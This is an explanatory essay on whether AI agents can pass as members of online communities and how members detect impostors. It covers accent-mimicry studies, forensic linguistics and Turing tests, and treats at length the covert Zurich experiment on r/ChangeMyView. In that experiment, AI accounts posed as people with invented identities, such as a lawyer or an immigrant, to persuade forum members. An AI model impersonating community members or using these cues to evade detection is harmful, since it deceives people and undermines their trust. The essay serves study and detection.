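# Can AI agents pass as community insiders, and how do communities detect them?

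## What it means to pass as an insider

In the Book of Judges, the men of Gilead defeat the tribe of Ephraim and seize the Jordan River crossings that the survivors need to get home. When a fugitive denies being an Ephraimite, the guards tell him to say "shibboleth". Ephraimites say "sibboleth", and the guards kill everyone who does, forty-two thousand in the Holy See's English text. This test is the oldest well-known speech test for membership, and *shibboleth* now means a cue, usually of speech, that insiders produce without effort and outsiders tend to get wrong.

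Communities still test newcomers, though usually less violently. The members of a motorcycle forum, a patients' group or a criminal gang want to know who belongs, and some newcomers have reasons to lie about it. Until recently, all of these liars were people. Now a language model, a program that has learned to write and converse from vast amounts of text, can also run an account. Can such an account be accepted as a member, and how might the real members detect it?

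A *community insider* is a person whom a group's members recognise as one of them through shared language, knowledge, history and ties. An *impostor* is any human or machine that falsely presents itself as an insider. *Passing* means being accepted as an insider by the people whose judgement counts in that community, so fooling an outsider does not qualify.

A *cue* is any observable feature that people use to judge whether someone belongs. *IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the vocabulary of two extremist forums. Sociologists judged whether seeing someone use each word in a neutral setting would raise their expectation that the person belonged. Of 3,050 candidate words per forum, they accepted 1,401 from Incels, a misogynist forum, and only 399 from Stormfront, a white-supremacist one. Compounds built on a few recurring syllables inflate the Incels count,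 but communities clearly differ in how much their vocabulary reveals membership.

Impostors come in several kinds. An *undercover agent* joins under a false identity for the police or another organisation. Joseph Pistone of the FBI infiltrated two of New York's mafia families this way, according to *Criminal ISO other criminals*, a blog post on Diego Gambetta's book *Codes of the Underworld*. A *sockpuppet* is an extra account whose owner hides that they run it. Donath's *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* quotes a reader of Usenet, the network of text discussion groups that preceded web forums, who gave up blocking one persistent writer when the list of blocked names passed ten kilobytes, about half of it that man's aliases.

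An *AI agent* is a language model that runs an account and chooses its own actions over many steps, with little or no human control. The kinds can overlap. For example, if one person secretly deploys fifty agents on a forum, their accounts are also sockpuppets. A real member who uses a chatbot to tidy up a post is neither an AI agent nor an impostor.

### Seeming human and seeming to be one of us

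People often confuse seeming human with seeming to be a member of the community, and the best-known experiments on AI test only whether it seems human. In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and decides whether the other party is a person or a machine. *Who are you?* (2026) summarizes Jones and Bergen's versions of the test, in which judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, for a human in 73% of games when it was instructed to play a persona.

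A person can seem human and still not pass as an insider. In the spring of 1995, someone calling herself Cheryl, with the account name Ultimatego, began posting in Usenet's wedding groups. The regulars there planned weddings on small budgets and softened their advice with phrases like "in my opinion". Cheryl announced that balloons were vulgar and that people of taste had their invitations engraved. When she added that couples who could not afford a fully formal wedding should just go to city hall, a furious argument broke out. Nobody thought she was a machine, but someone suggested she was a troll, a person who poses as a sincere participant in order to start fights.

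The questions can also have different answers when the outsider is human. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compares PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board for humans, with Moltbook, a forum whose account holders are AI agents. The agents gossiped less than the PTT users. A human posing as an agent on Moltbook might therefore stand out by gossiping at the PTT rate.

Judges sometimes treat belonging to a group as evidence of being human. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Finnish judges questioned a person and a language model, and the researchers predicted that Finnish language and culture would help the judges do better than chance. In 36 games, the final verdict was right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and 3 judges were undecided. So local knowledge did not expose the model. But being Finnish does not make someone an insider in a smaller community, such as a particular Finnish hunting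 club.

### Four levels of passing

Passing gets harder as judges see more of an account and can test it more. The easiest case is a single post, read by someone who has no other information and cannot ask questions. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of case. Blind and sighted people described how they cross a street, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group. Judges then read the transcripts one at a time and decided which were genuine.

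Keeping up a conversation in a thread is harder, because each reply has to fit both what others have just written and the community's manners. Many humans fail at this. When America Online subscribers arrived on Usenet in the 1990s, they answered posts with just "yes", as they did in their own chat rooms. This was rude on Usenet, where each message had to make sense on its own, and the regulars concluded that the newcomers were thoughtless. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents at roughly this level, in ten-minute group chats with strangers.

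The next test is questioning by an insider, who can choose what to ask about. In the *imitation game*, a formal version of this test, a judge asks a real group member and a pretender typically six to eight questions and must say which is which. Sociologists use the game to measure interactional expertise, the ability to talk like a practitioner without being able to do what practitioners do. Donath gives the example of a job applicant, who can write anything in a résumé but needs actual knowledge to get through a long interview.

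Passing as an insider for months is harder still. One regular of the aquarium groups wrote several letters a day, kept nine species of one kind of fish and had a dry, pedantic voice that readers came to know. An impostor has to build up a history like that and never contradict it. Donath thinks the wedding groups might well have accepted Cheryl as a sort of resident chaperone if she had kept up the persona, but she went from proper grammar to name-calling.

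The ordering is rough, because an account that posts little can sit in a forum untested for a year, and one well-aimed question may be more likely to expose it than that whole year. Still, passing with a single post is poor evidence that an agent can withstand questioning, just as passing in a ten-minute chat says little about whether it could pass as a member for a year.

### Why some cues are reliable

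Each level is only as hard to pass as its cues are to fake. A cue separates insiders from impostors if it is easy for an insider to produce but more trouble for an impostor to fake than it is worth. Biologists apply the same reasoning to animals. A stag's huge horns are good evidence of strength because a weak stag could not carry them. Donath calls these hard-to-fake signals *assessment signals* and contrasts them with *conventional signals*, such as a powerlifter's T-shirt, which anyone can put on. Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, likewise hold that an accent can serve as a badge of membership only if it is hard to fake.

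Suppose a forum of boat restorers lets trusted members into a private marketplace, and that this trust is worth 60 hours of work to anyone who gets it (the numbers here are invented). An insider picked up the slang over years of working on boats, so using it takes perhaps one hour of extra care, for a net gain of 59 hours. An outsider would have to read old threads for 200 hours to get the slang right, for a net loss of 140. So no outsider learns it, and members are right to trust people who use it.

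If the outsider has a language model that can work from the forum's archive, and learning the slang now takes only 2 hours, the impostor's net gain is 58, almost the same as the insider's. Using the slang then gives no information about who belongs. The impostor could also run fifty accounts, which would take 100 hours and bring in 3,000 if all of them won trust.

Even before language models existed, the slang couldn't keep out every outsider. How reliable a cue is depends partly on the cue itself and partly on how much an outsider gains by getting in. A police force that valued a place inside at 5,000 hours would have spent the 200 hours needed to learn the slang.

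Technology has made cues unreliable before. Usenet software used to insert the sender's account name automatically, and readers could mostly rely on it because changing it took expertise. Then new programs let writers type in any name they liked. More recently, *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how language models affected job applications on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for one-off digital work. Before the models arrived, tailoring an application took effort, and it predicted who would finish the job. An application one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a programmer's chances as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. After the models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and it no longer predicted success.

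Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without the written signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The mechanism is the same as in the boat example, although freelancers are not infiltrators. The workers who lost out included honest people with real ability.

A community can respond by investigating newcomers. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, modelled this as a game much like bluffing in poker. Let *v* be the value of passing, *e* the effort of the attempt, *c* the penalty on detection and *p* the chance of getting through an investigation. An impostor who faces certain investigation can expect

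*pv* − (1 − *p*)*c* − *e*.

In the boat forum example, *v* = 60 and *e* = 2. If a detected impostor loses only the account, *c* is also 2. If the members' checks stop half of all impostors, an attempt is worth 30 − 1 − 2 = 27 hours, even when the members investigate everyone. They would have to stop about 94 impostors in 100 before an attempt was no longer worthwhile. When learning the slang took 200 hours, an attempt was not worthwhile even if the members investigated no one.

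In Fearon's model, investigating people who claim to belong is worthwhile only when the share of impostors among them exceeds *d*/(*l*(1 − *p*)), where *d* is the effort an investigation takes, *l* is the damage done by an impostor who gets in, and *p* is the chance that an impostor passes the investigation. If a check takes half an hour, a missed impostor does 20 hours of damage, and checks stop half of all impostors, the threshold is 5%. Below that share, moderators do better to let everyone in without checking.

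When a community checks some newcomers but not all, the share of impostors settles at the threshold where checking becomes worthwhile. This holds however badly impostors want to get in, because any rise above the threshold leads to more checking. Within that range, easier faking leads to more investigation, not more impostors. But genuine newcomers also face the extra investigation, and Fearon assumed for convenience that an investigation always clears a genuine member.

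### Hits, misses and false alarms

Real judges do not always clear the innocent. If a judge calls an impostor an impostor, that is a *hit*. If the judge takes the impostor for a real member, it is a *miss*. And if the judge takes a real member for an impostor or an AI, it is a *false alarm*. (Usage varies: Arsal and colleagues treat the genuine member as the thing to detect, so their "false alarm" is a pretender who gets through.)

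Yan and colleagues put 786 people into groups of three for a short text discussion, without telling them that some teammates might be AI agents. Afterwards, each participant labelled each teammate as human, AI or "not sure".

| Teammate | Called AI | Called human | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 217 (hits) | 358 (misses) | 110 | 685 |
| Human | 245 (false alarms) | 495 | 147 | 887 |

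Participants called 32% of the agents AI (the hit rate), but they also called 28% of the humans AI (the false-alarm rate), so an accusation was weak evidence that the accused was a machine. The usual measure of the gap between these rates, *d′* ("d-prime"), is zero for a judge who accuses humans and machines equally often. Here it was 0.117, with a margin of error that included zero. The agents worked from written instructions alone, without fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of texts.

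Any judge can raise the hit rate by becoming more suspicious, but this also produces more false alarms. A judge who accuses everybody will catch every impostor, so a hit rate alone is almost no evidence of skill. False alarms also occur outside group chats. In Jones and Bergen's earlier experiments with GPT-4, judges correctly identified the real humans as human in only 66% of games.

Whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm depends on the community. A miss may let in someone who gives dangerous advice or disrupts the discussion. A false alarm harms a person who did nothing wrong, often a beginner. Donath observed that groups with many trolls start to reject sincere naive questions, and that being falsely called a troll damages a person's reputation.

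She describes a "college junior" who asked a motorcycle group whether a very powerful Kawasaki would make a good first bike, adding that his father would buy him anything he wanted. Most readers called it bait, and a few pointed out that a student should have been writing from a university address. Others patiently advised him to start with something smaller. Yan and colleagues could count missed detections because they had placed the agents themselves. The motorcyclists never found out whether their student was real, and without that information a community cannot work out its own error rates.

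## The language cues that have exposed human impostors

Unlike the motorcyclists, researchers who stage an imposture know which speakers are fake, so they can test whether insiders judge more speakers correctly than strangers do. According to the University of Cambridge, the biggest experiment of this kind is about accents.

Goodman and colleagues chose seven accents from Britain and Ireland: Belfast, Dublin, Glasgow, north-east England, Bristol, Essex and received pronunciation (RP), the standard British accent. Native speakers of each recorded sentences designed to bring out the differences, such as "Kit strutted across the room". They then listened to recordings in the other accents and tried to mimic them. The researchers kept the attempts they thought most convincing, about six per accent, so that listeners would hear better-than-average fakes.

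Listeners who spoke one of the seven accents heard twelve clips of that accent, half of them fake. Listeners who spoke none of the seven heard fourteen clips, one real and one fake for each accent. The clips lasted two or three seconds. A listener who guessed, or who called every clip fake, would get half right. Of 12,290 answers, 7,613 were right, or about 62%.

Insiders did slightly better than strangers. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of a right answer was 62% to 73% for people judging their own accent and 56% to 65% for people who spoke with none of the seven accents. (These ranges and those below are 95% intervals, meaning that, given the model and the data, the true figure has a 95% probability of lying inside.) Every group of native listeners beat chance, but not every group of strangers did.

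The clips lasted only two seconds, and the researchers expect that longer ones would raise the scores. They cite unpublished work by Hoskin and Foulkes on asylum interviews, where officials sometimes use speech samples to check whether an applicant comes from Syria. With longer recordings, Syrians judged correctly about 90% to 100% of the time. Arabic speakers from elsewhere and non-Syrian linguists correctly rejected false claims about 85% to 88% of the time.

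Within Britain and Ireland, listeners' scores varied by region. The University of Cambridge reports scores of roughly 65% to 85% for listeners from Scotland, Ireland, Northern Ireland and north-east England, with Belfast the highest. Listeners from Essex, London and Bristol scored between just over 50% and about 75%.

But a high score could just mean that the fakes were bad. Testing whether insiders hear something that strangers miss requires comparing the two groups on the same accent. A 2024 comparison found a clear native advantage only for Dublin, Glasgow and north-east England. Belfast listeners showed no clear advantage, perhaps because strangers also found the fake Belfast accents easy to spot, or because there were too few Belfast listeners to be sure.

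In a 2025 follow-up, Goodman and colleagues put the same test on newspaper websites and collected 28,100 answers from 2,033 people, most of them in the United States.

| Listener's own accent | Listeners | Likely range of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 34 | 71–81% |
| Dublin | 42 | 71–80% |
| Belfast | 28 | 62–75% |
| Bristol | 4 | 52–78% |
| Essex | 8 | 46–69% |
| RP | 60 | 50–60% |
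| North-east England | 5 | 40–66% |
| None of the seven | 1,852 | 50–57% |

This time Belfast listeners did do better than strangers, as did those from Dublin and Glasgow. The groups from north-east England (five listeners), Bristol and Essex were too small to tell us anything. The sixty RP speakers judged their own accent about as badly as strangers judged all seven accents, so belonging to a group evidently does not make someone good at spotting its impostors.

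### Do threatened groups listen more closely?

Goodman and colleagues think history explains the pattern. Belfast, Dublin, Glasgow and north-east England have had centuries of tension with other groups, especially the south-east of England. On this account, conflict made the local accent a sign of loyalty and outsiders who faked it more dangerous, so people learned to listen for them. RP speakers faced no such threat. The Essex accent is also young, since many of its speakers moved from London in the past 25 years.

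The researchers borrow the mechanism from the economist Timur Kuran, who described how hats became political in India towards the end of British rule. A cheap homespun hat once showed only what its wearer could afford. As tension grew, people came to see homespun hats as Hindu and fur hats as Muslim, and anyone who wore the wrong one risked their reputation within their own group.

There is decent evidence that conflict changes how people speak. William Labov found in 1963 that the strength of islanders' local accents on Martha's Vineyard, off Massachusetts, correlated with how they saw themselves in relation to outsiders. In a 1977 experiment, Welsh speakers broadened their accents when an aggressive English interviewer questioned them. Neither study tested whether these people had also become better at recognizing a fake accent.

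The accent experiments do not settle this either. The researchers came up with the explanation after seeing which regions did well, and they had only seven accents to test it on. They also conflate two ideas. The paper stresses conflict between groups, while the university's summary stresses cultural homogeneity, but a close-knit place can be peaceful. Their test of whether a region's ethnic diversity predicted its scores was inconclusive.

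Another explanation is that some accents are easier to fake. Most people in Britain have heard a lot of RP, so the mimics may have done it well. The follow-up argues that the difference must lie in the listeners, because RP speakers scored no better than the mostly American strangers. That doesn't quite follow, because the strangers' score is an average over all seven accents, while the RP speakers heard only their own. The 2024 accent-by-accent comparison is stronger evidence, because Dubliners and Glaswegians heard things that strangers missed. The listeners do seem to matter, then, but whether conflict trained them is still a guess.

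If the guess is right, a forum that has dealt with trolls for years should detect impostors better than one with little trolling. But it might just accuse more people, as Donath saw on Usenet. Greater suspicion cannot explain the accent scores, because half the clips were genuine and indiscriminately calling more of them fake would not have raised a listener's score.

### #YourSlipIsShowing

Dialect still shows in writing, even though accents don't. In June 2014 the hashtag #EndFathersDay spread on Twitter. Many of the accounts behind it claimed to belong to Black feminists who wanted Father's Day abolished. Shafiqah Hudson, a Black feminist who used Twitter a lot, did not believe Black women had written these posts. I'Nasah Crockett, another Black feminist, traced the campaign to 4chan, an anonymous message board. Hudson then started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, named after a Southern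 expression for something that should be hidden but is in plain view. Other users posted suspected accounts under it so that everyone could see and block them.

Hudson and Crockett named several things that had given the accounts away, the most obvious being the language. The impostors wrote a mangled version of African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. For example, "she be working" means that she works regularly, and a speaker of the dialect would not normally use it to say that she is at work this minute. Someone who has only noticed that the dialect uses "be" a lot will put it in the wrong places, and the mistake is as plain to a native speaker as "I am knowing him" is to other speakers of English.

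The impostors' opinions also exposed them. They called for abolishing Father's Day, a demand that Black feminists were not making and that sounded like what their opponents imagined they wanted. An outsider can get every word of a dialect right and still make this mistake, because knowing what members argue about takes a different kind of familiarity.

Contempt for the group is a separate cue from implausible opinions, although the two often appear together. A real member may sincerely hold a view that everyone else in the group thinks is absurd, but she is much less likely to write as if people like her were a joke. The 4chan accounts read as caricatures because the people behind them despised the women they were imitating.

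Finally, nobody in the community knew the impostors. Black feminists on Twitter had friends, colleagues and old arguments in common, and the impostors shared none of these. That would have counted against them even if their language had been perfect.

Unlike the case of the motorcyclists, this one has outside confirmation, because the activity on 4chan showed that there really was a campaign. But it did not show that every account on the list belonged to the campaign. No one counted the genuine women whom the hashtag exposed by mistake, or the impostors whom nobody noticed. Since the cues all appeared together, we also cannot tell which would have been enough alone.

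These impostors were also playing a prank and may not have tried very hard. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran false American accounts around the 2016 presidential election, also posed as Black activists, but it used paid staff, who have a good reason to hide any contempt they feel and to voice opinions their audience already holds. To detect such staff, a community might have to rely on grammar and on whether anyone knows the account.

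### Why faked language goes wrong

The mangled dialect of 2014 has a close parallel in police work. Forensic linguists, who examine disputed texts for investigators and courts, sometimes encounter a native speaker pretending to be a foreigner. *Disguise and imitation of language style in WhatsApp messages* (de Boer, Blackwell and van der Houwen, 2023) reviews the research on such disguises. Real learners make errors that reflect what they have and have not yet learned, while pretenders tend to be inconsistent in the kind and number of their errors and often give themselves away with a perfectly chosen idiom. Because a single error proves nothing, forensic linguists look at the pattern of errors across the whole text.

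One study in the review, Bredthauer (2013), examined texts with a manipulated style from real cases in the files of Germany's federal police. They were typically shorter than authentic texts, perhaps because keeping up a disguise takes concentration. They contained inconsistent errors in spelling, grammar and vocabulary, and in longer texts the writers tended to slip back into their usual style towards the end. If this holds for forums, an impostor's first post is the hardest to judge.

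People can be wrong about how impostors disguise their writing. In a study by Marko (2017), German and English speakers expected others to disguise their writing by posing as foreigners. When they had to disguise their own, they rarely did this, and mostly made arbitrary changes such as deliberate misspellings. Moderators may therefore look for the wrong disguise if they rely on what seems obvious.

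Copying a particular person is also easier than these failures suggest. De Boer, Blackwell and van der Houwen asked 120 Dutch students to imagine that their friend Lieke had died in dubious circumstances while staying with them, and that they had to write to her mother or another friend from her phone as if she were still alive. Some students only had to hide their own style, while others had fifteen minutes with two or three pages of Lieke's real conversations and had to write as she did. Both groups changed their writing considerably, but those who had seen her messages changed it more.

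The study measured how far the students moved away from their own style, not whether Lieke's mother would have believed them. But it is a reason to be cautious about relying on surface features. Software that attributes texts to authors can also be misled. In the studies that de Boer and colleagues review, it does about as well as chance when writers disguise their style, and it mostly attributes an imitation to the person imitated. It may still be able to recognise deceptive writing as a distinct style, even when it can't identify the writer.

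### When one writer secretly replaces another

Spelling and punctuation are fairly easy to copy, but people also notice other cues, which the linguists Tim Grant and Nicci MacLeod studied for the British police. After police remove a child from an abuser's reach, an officer may get permission to continue the child's online conversations to identify and arrest the abuser. The abuser has good reason to be suspicious and already knows how the child writes.

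In *Assuming Identities Online*, Grant and MacLeod simulated online impersonation in an experiment. The participants were twelve undergraduates starting an English language degree, twelve postgraduates trained in linguistics and twelve police officers training for undercover work online. They worked in groups of three. In each fifteen-minute chat, one person, the judge, exchanged instant messages with a second. At some point a third person took over the second's keyboard and tried to continue in the same style. The judge then had to say when the switch had happened, how confident they were and what had made them think so. Participants took turns in all three roles.

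The impersonators' preparation varied by session. In one, they knew nothing about the style of the person they were impersonating. In another, they watched that person type before taking over. For a third, they had about a week to study transcripts of the person's earlier chats.

The judges knew that a switch was coming, so the experiment tested whether they could find it. It did not measure how many people would have become suspicious on their own. The judges were more like a moderator who has received a complaint about an account than a member casually reading a thread.

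Changes in spelling, capitals and punctuation usually aroused suspicion first. An impersonator who got these wrong was easy to detect, but getting them right was not enough. The undergraduates, who had no linguistic training, mentioned timing or message length in 69% of their judgements. Someone who had been sending quick, short replies began to pause or to write in paragraphs. Judges trained in linguistics also commented on what a message was meant to do, for instance whether the writer asked something directly or only hinted.

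Some of this may come from the experiment itself. Handing over a keyboard takes a moment, and a person thinking about someone else's punctuation probably types more slowly. Grant and MacLeod (2020), in *Experimental Results*, use the judges' stated reasons to work out which features matter most to a person's identity in writing, but people are often poor at explaining their own hunches. A judge who felt that something was off might have settled on typing speed afterwards because it was easy to name.

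Preparation changed what the impersonators noticed. Untrained students who had a week with the transcripts noted features such as capitals and punctuation but mostly overlooked how the other person took turns, changed the subject or avoided a question. The postgraduates noted both, as did the police officers after a course in linguistics. Even so, De Boer and colleagues report that in Grant and MacLeod's later work, undercover officers were better at imitating vocabulary, spelling and punctuation than at imitating what people do with their messages.

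All of this concerns the imitation of one particular person. Grant and MacLeod's judges had usually chatted with the real person for at least five minutes before the switch, so they could compare the impostor with that person. Forum members can make the same comparison when someone buys or steals a regular's account, but they don't yet know how a newcomer writes. They can only compare the newcomer with the group as a whole, and writing varies a good deal more within a group than within one person's posts.

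### Which cues have evidence behind them

The cues fall into five kinds, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Kind of cue | What gives the impostor away | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | Misused dialect, erratic errors, a sudden change in punctuation | Experiments and police case files |
| Vocabulary | Missing or misused slang | Expert ratings of words |
| Shared references | Not knowing what every member knows | Imitation games, with mixed results |
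| Attitudes | Opinions no member holds, contempt for the group | Anecdote |
| Ways of responding | Odd timing, message length or turn-taking | Judges' stated reasons in experiments |

Spelling and grammar are the cues best supported by evidence. Impostors also copy them first, so a mistake is good evidence against an account, but correct usage is weak evidence in its favour. Dialect may be harder to fake than punctuation because it has rules that a few pages of samples will not reveal. This is a reasonable inference from research on people pretending to be foreign, but the direct evidence for it is still Hudson and Crockett's case.

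Imitation games, such as those with blind and sighted players, have tested whether shared references expose impostors, though local knowledge did not help the Finnish judges. The evidence on vocabulary is less direct, because the sociologists who rated words from Incels and Stormfront were not trying to tell real members from fakes.

A community's ways of responding look promising for spotting impostors because undercover officers found them hard to imitate even after training. America Online newcomers on Usenet also stood out by how they responded, although they were not impostors.

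Of all the cues, attitudes have the weakest evidence behind them. It consists of stories, such as those about the 4chan accounts and Cheryl in the wedding groups, that people tell because the impostor failed. Attitudes are also the riskiest cue to rely on, since every community has real members whose opinions the others can't stand.

It is unclear whether insiders read any of these written cues better than strangers do. The accent experiments compared insiders with strangers directly and found that insiders did better, in some places by a large margin. Grant and MacLeod instead compared people with and without training in linguistics, which is different from being an insider. Glaswegians can recognize a fake Glaswegian accent in two seconds about three times in four, but that result doesn't show how well boat restorers can recognize someone posing as one in writing.

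## The view that AI agents already pass

A language model already knows most of what a human impostor would have to learn about how a community writes. On one view, this advantage is enough for AI agents to pass already as insiders in communities that meet in writing. The evidence comes from a real forum where AI accounts argued with members for four months, and from Turing tests in which judges knew that one participant was a machine but often misidentified which one.

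### The Zurich experiment

r/ChangeMyView is a forum on the discussion site Reddit with almost four million users. Someone posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts there whose comments came from language models, without telling the members or the moderators.

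*Can AI Change Your View?* describes the team's method. A program first dropped every post that required knowledge of events after 2023, because some of the models had no information about later events. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the *generic* condition, the models received only the post. In the *personalised* condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the *community-aligned* condition, the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on earlier comments that won deltas, so that it would match the forum's style and unwritten norms. The other two conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024.

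For each post, the software generated 16 replies, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher read the winner, and an account posted it after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

The accounts answered 1,061 posts. More than half of these later disappeared from the forum, which left 478 to analyse.

| Source of the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
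|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalised replies did better than 99% of the members who commented regularly. The accounts also earned over 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. The researchers reported that no user raised the concern that AI might have written the comments, and took this as a hint that networks of such accounts could blend into online communities.

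The success rates may be somewhat inflated. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8 per 100. That total presumably includes comments on deleted posts, whose posters may never have had the chance to award a delta. Even so, the rate is more than twice the human rate.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called deceiving people who had not consented one of the worst violations of research ethics. The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university formally warned the lead researcher but judged the risks minimal, and the team decided not to publish.

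### Why persuading is not passing

The version trained to write like a successful member persuaded people about half as often as the versions without that training. Nobody has established why. Imitating humans may bring a model closer to human results, and human replies on this forum nearly always fail to persuade. Some comments may also have won their deltas because the poster was already wavering, and a model trained on those would learn many habits unrelated to persuasion. The choice of model may also explain the gap, since the fine-tuned version ran only on GPT-4o and the others used three models.

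If imitating members made one version the least persuasive, that version may also have been the best at passing as a member. Nobody asked members to distinguish the experiment's comments from real ones, so we don't know. A poster can award a delta to a convincing argument while suspecting that a chatbot wrote it. Ordinary members earn deltas about 3% of the time, so an account that earns them six times as often is behaving less like a member.

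The comments differed from members' writing in other ways too. The moderators released an archive of them with Reddit's permission, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) compared its 1,532 comments with counter-arguments by human members. The AI accounts were more adversarial and appealed to authority more often. They also relied more on outside sources, where humans drew on their own experience. Half of the comments were between 200 and 256 words long, a narrow range for 33 supposedly different people. Only two comments in the archive appealed to the forum's norms, although 43% claimed an identity or personal history for the account, such as being a lawyer or an immigrant.

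Members could in principle have noticed any of this, but it is much easier to see in an archive of known fakes than in one comment among dozens. The archive does not record which condition produced each comment, so it cannot show whether the fine-tuned version stood out less.

### From "nobody objected" to "nobody noticed"

The claim that the accounts passed rests mainly on members' silence, but the forum's rules discouraged members from voicing suspicions. When the CMV Mod Team revealed the experiment in *META* (2025), it assured members that Rule 3 would not stop them from discussing the fake AI accounts in that thread, which implies that the rule normally restricts such accusations. Members who suspected a bot might have scrolled past or written privately to the moderators, and the researchers would have seen neither.

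Suppose that one in twenty of the 1,061 posters suspected a machine, and that each of those had a one in fifty chance of saying so in public (both rates are invented). About 53 posters would then have been suspicious, and the chance that none of them spoke up would be 0.98⁵³, or roughly a third. So a fair number of people could have noticed without anyone saying so. But if half of the posters had been suspicious, the chance of complete silence would have been about 1 in 45,000. Unless people were even more reluctant to speak than assumed here, most of the posters probably took the accounts for human, or at least did not give the matter much thought.

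Reddit itself was less accepting. Its administrators had already removed some of the accounts for breaking the site's terms of service when the researchers gave the moderators their list. Jaidka and Ahmed count 34 accounts, and the moderators listed 13 as still active when they told the members in April 2025, so about twenty had gone. The moderators gave no dates for the removals, but the researchers first wrote to them in March, just after the trial ended, so Reddit probably removed at least some accounts during the trial. It may have acted on how the accounts were registered and operated, which a platform can see and readers can't, rather than on how the comments read. Whatever the reason, the removed accounts did not manage to stay in the community, even if the members found their comments convincing.

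The accounts also had more human help than an AI agent would. A researcher reviewed every comment before it was posted. The stated purpose was to catch harmful content, but a person reading for harm will also notice a reply that misses the point or sounds like a chatbot. The filter on recent events removed another source of mistakes, because members discuss current news and a model whose knowledge stops in 2023 would have been most likely to get that wrong.

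The accounts also did not have to keep up a conversation. The archive's 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so an account almost always left one comment in a thread and never returned. Each account left about 46 comments on average. The experiment thus shows AI-written text passing repeatedly among real members at the easiest of the four levels, the single post. No laboratory study of single posts can show that, but the experiment does not show what would have happened if members had asked questions.

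### When the judges know a machine is there

Turing tests avoid the problem of silence because every judge has to give a verdict. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge chat on a split screen with a person on one side and a program on the other. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was the human. A judge who guessed would choose the program as the human half the time, so a program passes if judges choose it about that often or more.

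The judges and human witnesses were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid participants from Prolific, a site for online studies. They played 1,023 games. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the program for the human.

| Program | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
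| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

The study included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could recognise an obvious machine. Across both groups, GPT-4.5 with a persona won 73% of its games and Llama 3.1 won 56%. A perfect imitation of a human would win only half. Jones and Bergen attribute this to judges comparing each party with their own idea of how people write, which GPT-4.5 fitted better than the actual people did. An impostor in a forum gets the same benefit if it sounds the way members expect a member to sound.

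The persona was a set of instructions to write as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without these instructions, both models lost most of their games, and GPT-4.5 did not do reliably better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that takes. If so, the results partly measure the skill of the people who wrote the persona. Relying on that skill would be an obstacle in a small community, where an outsider writing the persona may not know what a convincing member is like.

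The games between students come closest to testing whether a program can pass as a community insider. Students share slang, courses and places to eat, and a judge could ask about any of them. Although the researchers had told the models about the current psychology courses, the student judges did better than the online participants against every program. Yet they picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 74 of 107 games. This is some evidence that an agent can pass as an insider when insiders question it, but a typical conversation had only eight messages, so a judge could ask around four questions. The student body of a large university is also a loose community, since most of its members don't know one another.

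It is unclear how much the common ground helped. The students were on average 18 years younger than the online participants and asked more questions about logic and mathematics. They also did better with almost every kind of question, including kinds unrelated to campus life.

Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute test with 205 online participants and conversations of exactly fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, from August 2025, with the same persona. It won 59% of its games, while Llama 3.1 won 56% and ELIZA 17%. Llama had won 65% against similar judges in the short games, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little, but they still did no better than guessing.

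### A test that the machine failed

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. Of their 37 judges, 36 identified the program, GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023. Temtsin and colleagues argue that earlier experiments departed from Turing's instructions, above all by limiting the time. Their judges, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, practised beforehand, sat alone in a room with one laptop for each conversation, and took as long as they liked. Half of the games lasted more than twelve minutes.

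The researchers also ran the game from which Turing derived his test, in which a man pretends to be a woman. The judges were right in only 16 of those 37 games, so they were not especially good at catching pretenders, and the machine was far easier to catch than the men.

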